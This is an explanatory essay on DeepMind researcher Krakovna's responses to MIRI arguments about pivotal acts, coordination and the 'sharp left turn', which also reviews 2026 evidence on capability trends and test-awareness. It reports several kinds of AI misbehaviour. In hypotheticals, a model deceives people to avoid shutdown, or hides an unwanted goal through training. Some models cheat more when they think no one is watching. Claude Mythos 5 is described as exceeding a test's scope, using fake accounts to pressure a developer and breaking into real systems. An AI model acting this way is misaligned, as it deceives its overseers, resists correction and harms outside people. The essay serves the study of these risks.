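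Several other items depend on this argument. For example, Yudkowsky claimed that people could not check any AI output powerful enough to save the world. One team member rejected that claim because it assumed a pivotal act. If an AI only has to contribute to alignment research, or help show governments the danger, people can check its work in smaller pieces.

The team's answers on the pivotal act ranged from "mostly agree" to strong disagreement. Even the person who mostly agreed thought that a strategy people could understand, carried out at human speed, would probably be enough. Another accepted that someone must end the period of acute risk, but thought humans could do it without an AGI. The strongest critic reversed Yudkowsky's picture of a tiny group responsible for saving the world. They expected a tiny group to want a dangerously ambitious AGI and the vast majority of people to oppose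 it. The task would be to help the majority get its way, for example through better regulation.

In the interview, Krakovna called a pivotal act "a very risky and bad idea" because deploying a powerful system to stop everyone else from deploying one is itself dangerous. She also objected that the framing "bakes in the assumption" that nothing else could work, which depends on MIRI's pessimism about whether people can slow down or agree on safety standards. She preferred to keep working on cooperation and alignment research, which could steadily lower the chance that anyone deploys an unaligned system.

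Her first objection would not have persuaded Yudkowsky. He had himself compared such a system to a nuclear core that melts down without active safeguards, but he thought the alternatives were worse. Only her objection about cooperation could defeat his argument, because the argument assumes that coordination fails, and without that assumption nobody needs to take the risk.

Christiano had made the same point in 2022, arguing that a company powerful enough to restrict computing worldwide could also dictate a new world order, and that governments would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. He agreed with Yudkowsky that stopping the development of powerful AI was a hard policy problem of a kind that countries had often failed to solve. But he put the chance of success through ordinary politics much higher than Yudkowsky put the overall chance of survival. He has since grown more alarmed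 but still favors the same remedy, and in 2026 he called for domestic and international coordination and for companies to slow down as necessary.

### Would cooperation work?

The team was split on Yudkowsky's claim that the world can't just decide not to build AGI. One member thought a worldwide agreement would be very difficult but that Western AI companies could cooperate, which might end the period of acute risk or at least buy time. Krakovna said much the same in the interview.

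The April 2026 writer thought Yudkowsky's claim was probably wrong. The writer argued that training the best models takes ever more computing power and the work of hundreds of thousands of people, so governments could hold AI back for more than two years if they were serious. A commenter answered that Yudkowsky had allowed for delay, but thought it would only postpone the deadline unless progress in hardware and software stopped everywhere. The commenter read Yudkowsky correctly, but some of Krakovna's colleagues were hoping for such a delay to give alignment research time to catch up.

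The survey also lists work the team might do to encourage cooperation, including compute governance (controls on the chips and data centres that AI needs) and publication norms (shared rules about which research to keep private). In her review, Krakovna reported that the team was working on basically everything in the list of possible projects. She had also become somewhat more optimistic about global cooperation, because AI governance had made a lot of progress during 2023 and many more people had endorsed the concern about risk.

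Publication norms respond to Yudkowsky's worry that published algorithms help weaker groups catch up, but they do little good if outsiders can steal the algorithms. In November 2026, Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently gained enough access to both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems to extract most of their work on algorithms. Constantin reports that Christiano wanted AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they had fixed their security, which might take six to 12 months. Christiano admitted that few people shared his view.

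Shah told 80,000 Hours that a company can get out of a public commitment whenever it wants to. His example was Anthropic, which used the word "commit" in the first version of its safety policy and later softened much of that language. He would trust outside auditors more, if they had good access to the companies. As Wiblin summarizes his view, AI will probably speed up safety research about as much as it speeds up the research that makes AI more capable, but governance will fall behind. That is a problem for Krakovna's hopes, because agreements between companies need someone to check them.

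Some of the cooperation she hoped for has begun. Chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Asking for such tools falls far short of slowing down. In November, Christiano thought a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one, but he did not say what anyone's position was.

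## What is the sharp left turn, and could a model be aligned before it?

Agreements between AI companies take time, and Soares's argument implies that people may have very little. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares guessed that some team will eventually build a system whose skills carry over to new fields so well that it masters physics, bioengineering and psychology, and can threaten the whole world. It wouldn't need training in the most dangerous things it could do. Soares called this leap a "sharp left turn" and predicted that the system's good behaviour would not carry over to new fields along with its skills.

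His central analogy is with human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that passed on more of their genes. The apes knew nothing about genes. They ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. Their descendants became clever enough to land on the moon, although selection had never favoured skill at building rockets. They also came to understand genetic fitness, but didn't adopt it as their goal. They kept pursuing the same pleasures, and invented condoms so that they could have sex without having children.

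Soares imagined a company, OpenMind, making the same mistake. It trains its AI in video games to follow instructions, to let certain characters remove it from play and to avoid strip-mining the landscape. The AI also answers moral questions well, so the team concludes that alignment is easy. After the sharp left turn, the AI still reasons accurately, but it no longer accepts shutdown and will deceive people to avoid being shut down.

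He expected this difference because systems learn the same lessons about accurate thinking from many kinds of training. Those lessons help with any goal, so learning them doesn't make a system more likely to adopt the goals people want. Almost any goal also gives the system a reason to keep running, which works against a trained habit of accepting shutdown.

The analogy rests on a single case, and Soares acknowledged that developers can foresee problems and adjust their training, which natural selection could not do. He also admitted that his view is hard to test in advance, since he expected AI systems to do well on alignment tests before the turn. A technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind, or seeing AI pass certain levels of ability without a turn, though he couldn't specify which levels.

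### Krakovna's version

In the interview, Krakovna said the argument sounded concerning but "a bit vague", and that her colleagues had interpreted it in different ways. She also thought it lacked a mechanism, since Soares had pointed to evolution without explaining what would happen inside a machine-learning system.

Her team's written breakdown has three claims. The first is that capabilities will generalize far, meaning that a system will perform well in many domains without specific training. The second is that alignment techniques that worked before will fail during this transition. The third is that humans won't be able to intervene, because they either won't notice in time or will notice but be unable to fix the problem. The first claim is needed because nobody is going to train an AI specifically to disempower humanity.

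The written version of the argument includes two optional claims that make the threat worse. Claim 1a is that capabilities in different domains will all generalize at the same time, and claim 1b is that they will do so in a sudden jump. In the interview, however, Krakovna gave the sudden jump as the first claim. Evidence of gradual progress would therefore count against the argument she gave Trazzi, but not against the main claims of the written version.

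### How a machine could make the turn

In one mechanism her team proposed, an AI starts to learn outside the training process. At first, it improves only when gradient descent adjusts its weights, and its developers can test it as they go. Then they give it a memory, or it starts writing notes to itself. It records what worked and builds on those notes in later tasks, much as human culture accumulates knowledge far faster than genes change. Eventually it may learn more from its notes than from training. Alignment methods that adjust the weights would have little effect on this new learning.

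Withholding memory from an AI might not prevent this, because if people act on its outputs, its later inputs can carry information about what it said before. An AI might also find a more efficient way to reason, and so do a week's worth of thinking with the computing power it once needed for a day's.

The other mechanism is a capability overhang, in which a system has many strong skills but lacks one that it needs to use them together. Suppose a plan has five steps, each requiring a different skill. If the system succeeds at four of the steps 90% of the time and at the fifth only 1% of the time, the plan works about 0.7% of the time. If the success rate on the fifth step rises to 90%, the plan works 59% of the time, although the other four skills haven't changed.

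The missing ingredient could be situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and how people train, test and use it. A model might be good at programming and predicting people but never apply those skills to its own situation. Once it understands that it is a program on a company's computers and that the company may retrain it, it can use those facts in its plans.

### Aligning the model first

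In the second part of the series, Krakovna and her co-authors described the plan they considered most promising for surviving a sharp left turn. Researchers would find a goal-aligned model before the turn, meaning one that has beneficial goals and can reason about them. The model would then try to preserve those goals through the transition, with some human help. The plan would reduce the need for techniques like interpretability to keep working during the turn.

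The search depends on the model's goals and whether it understands its situation. For example, an AI assistant's goal might be to help its users or to keep them talking for as long as possible.

| What the assistant wants | Does it know it is in training? | What the researchers should do |
|---|---|---|
| To help users | No | Train it to understand its situation |
| To help users | Yes | Keep it, since it is goal-aligned |
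| To keep users talking | No | Restart the search |
| To keep users talking | Yes | Restart, if they can detect the deception |

They would also restart if a model understood its situation but had no goals, or if they saw a jump in capabilities coming and the model was not yet goal-aligned.

The order matters because situational awareness gives a model a reason to protect whatever goals it already has. An assistant that wants long conversations and knows nothing about training will pad its answers, and researchers can see the fault and correct it. If it learns about training before they correct it, it can work out that padding would lead them to change its goal. It may then give short answers until its release. Those answers would score well, so gradient descent would leave the unwanted goal in place. An assistant that already wants to help would also try to protect its goal, but people would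 want it to succeed.

Training may not follow such a clean order. One commenter argued that an AI can't aim at human flourishing before it understands humans, and that it can't understand them without situational awareness. On this view, researchers should ask whether a model's goals stay safe as its awareness grows. Other theorists expect a model's goals and its understanding of the world to improve together. That doesn't have to lead to deception, because training might replace the model's crude early goals with its improving understanding of what its developers are training it to do.

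### Why the plan might fail

Krakovna and her co-authors had serious doubts about finding a goal-aligned model at all. There may be far more ways for a model to be deceptive than to have beneficial goals, and training may favour the deceptive ones. Interpretability research at the time could reveal how a network stores simple facts, but not its complex goals and beliefs. Companies also might not pay to restart repeatedly.

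Even a goal-aligned model would have to notice that its goals might change. The authors thought it could probably do this before it became good at planning in general, since predicting a change in your goals is easier than achieving them. Many people who aren't especially good planners can foresee that a trip to Las Vegas might turn them into gamblers. A model that foresaw such a change could avoid the new way of thinking that would cause it. But if claim 1a is right and all capabilities arrive together, the model would gain this foresight only during the turn, too late for the plan to work.

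People kept many of their values when they developed language and writing, which might suggest that a model could keep its goals too. But the authors noted that values like friendship and social status may have survived because they stayed useful, not because anyone worked to preserve them.

A commenter thought the post had missed the main danger. A model might keep its old goals perfectly and still stop doing what people want, because doing what they wanted was never the best way to achieve those goals. For example, if the assistant's real goal is for users to say they are satisfied, helping them is the best method it has while it is weak. A much more capable assistant might find it easier to manipulate them.

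Krakovna replied that she counted generalizing goals correctly as part of preserving them, and agreed that it was a significant challenge. She expected a model that sincerely wanted to help people to ask for feedback when its understanding of the world changed. That is reasonable, but it doesn't help researchers tell a sincere model from one that only looks helpful. A co-author conceded that the plan avoids the problem by assuming goal-alignment, and that a lot depends on whether the first model's goals are really beneficial.

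### Did readers miss the mechanism?

A LessWrong reviewer disagreed that Soares had only pointed to an analogy. The reviewer tried to spell out the account in Soares's post of how alignment breaks down, after repeatedly meeting people in the field who had read the post and missed that account.

Early in training, a network may be a jumble of rules of thumb that together roughly pursue some goal. Parts that are better at achieving goals raise the network's score more, so gradient descent strengthens them. Eventually a single coherent planner may replace the jumble. The planner can have different goals and can store them differently. Nothing in the training favours a planner that shares the old goals over one that doesn't but scores as well.

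This would happen within ordinary training, unlike learning from notes. It is a problem for Krakovna's plan because a model that tries to preserve its goals has little control over how gradient descent changes its weights. But there is little evidence for it. The agent that ran past its coin shows that training can fail to distinguish between two goals, but nobody saw a coherent planner take over from a jumble. The reviewer admitted that they hadn't worked on the problem and didn't understand it well. Soares's post explains why he expected a model's skills to generalize further than its intended goals, but Krakovna was right that he didn't say how this would happen in a neural network.

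Krakovna later reviewed her team's breakdown and still endorsed it. She now saw the sharp left turn as a special case of the team's consensus threat model, in which a capable system seeks power for a goal nobody intended. That broader model requires capabilities to generalize far and humans to fail to intervene, but capabilities don't have to arrive all at once or in a sudden jump. It probably also requires a weaker form of the claim about alignment techniques, such as interpretability failing to catch a system's deceptive reasoning. She thought most such failures would not come from techniques being fundamentally unsuited to more powerful systems, so gradual progress and fairly ordinary mistakes could still lead to catastrophe.

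### Has progress been sudden?

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

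The growth rate of the time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could more than double or halve the horizons.

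A model that had made a sudden leap on these tasks would stand far above the trend, so the steady trend is evidence against claim 1b so far. It doesn't rule out a leap by the next model, especially one caused by an overhang, because the missing skill might not affect performance on METR's tasks until a model acquired it. Time horizons also don't measure whether a model's alignment is keeping up with its capabilities.

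Steady growth can still leave people very little time. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold a year. If that continued, it would go from 27 hours to 2,000 hours, a working year, in about 22 months.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* describes a clear acceleration in several measures, apparently beginning with the reasoning models of 2024, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Krakovna's team suggested in 2022 that learning to reason this way could set off a sharp left turn. This reasoning did speed up progress, but the gains were spread over a series of models.

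AI's growing role in AI research may be speeding up that research again. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times as fast. AI probably accounts for most of the increase. Soares considered AI improving itself a possible route to a sharp left turn, but not a necessary one.

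Claim 1a looks weaker, because progress has been uneven across domains. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training works best where a computer can check the answer, which helps explain why models have improved faster at programming than at judgement. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models have also improved on tasks that are hard to score, so this gap may not last.

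### Models that suspect a test

Krakovna's plan is for researchers to delay a model's situational awareness until its goals are good. But models have already become quite situationally aware, while researchers still can't verify their goals. Hsu and Arnesen note in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) that models often state that they are in a test and speculate about its purpose. Chow reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (2026) that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models within months.

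Deceptive alignment requires more than recognizing a test. Hsu and Arnesen, who work at OpenAI, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests, whereas a model that behaved well only to pass would do better in them. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference to its score, but telling it what the test was for did. A wrong description of the test's purpose moved the score in the opposite direction from a correct one.

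A newer model, Anthropic's Fable 5.2, reacted differently. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave it a task with an obvious way to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when told at the start of the prompt that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This suggests that a good test result may overstate how well Fable 5.2 behaves elsewhere, though it comes from a couple of days' work on one task and doesn't show that the model has a hidden goal.

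Experts already disagree about how to interpret such results. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, both found that models newer than Claude Mythos 5 behaved better. They disagreed about whether the cause was improved training or the models' awareness of being tested.

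### Did people notice the warnings?

In the interview, Krakovna said people might intervene, for example, by stopping a system's training when they detected a turn coming, agreeing on safety standards, or noticing "warning shots" and learning from them. There were such warning shots from several AI systems in 2026.

AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately gave it internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests and published a report in August. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes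 made before most testing resumed around the start of October, including real-time monitoring of tests and tighter limits on internet access.

Anthropic found four more cases in tests by an outside partner. The partner's instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet, where it broke into other organizations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 records of past tests. The search missed some records, so the company didn't find the fourth case, from January, until August. It then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as severe.

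These responses count against the claim that humans can't intervene, at least with current models. But one break-in went unnoticed for about seven months, even though Anthropic found no sign that the models had tried to hide anything in any of the four cases. A model that hid its actions would be harder to catch.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor security and partly to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had already described both faults in reports on earlier models, but noticing them had not been enough to fix them.
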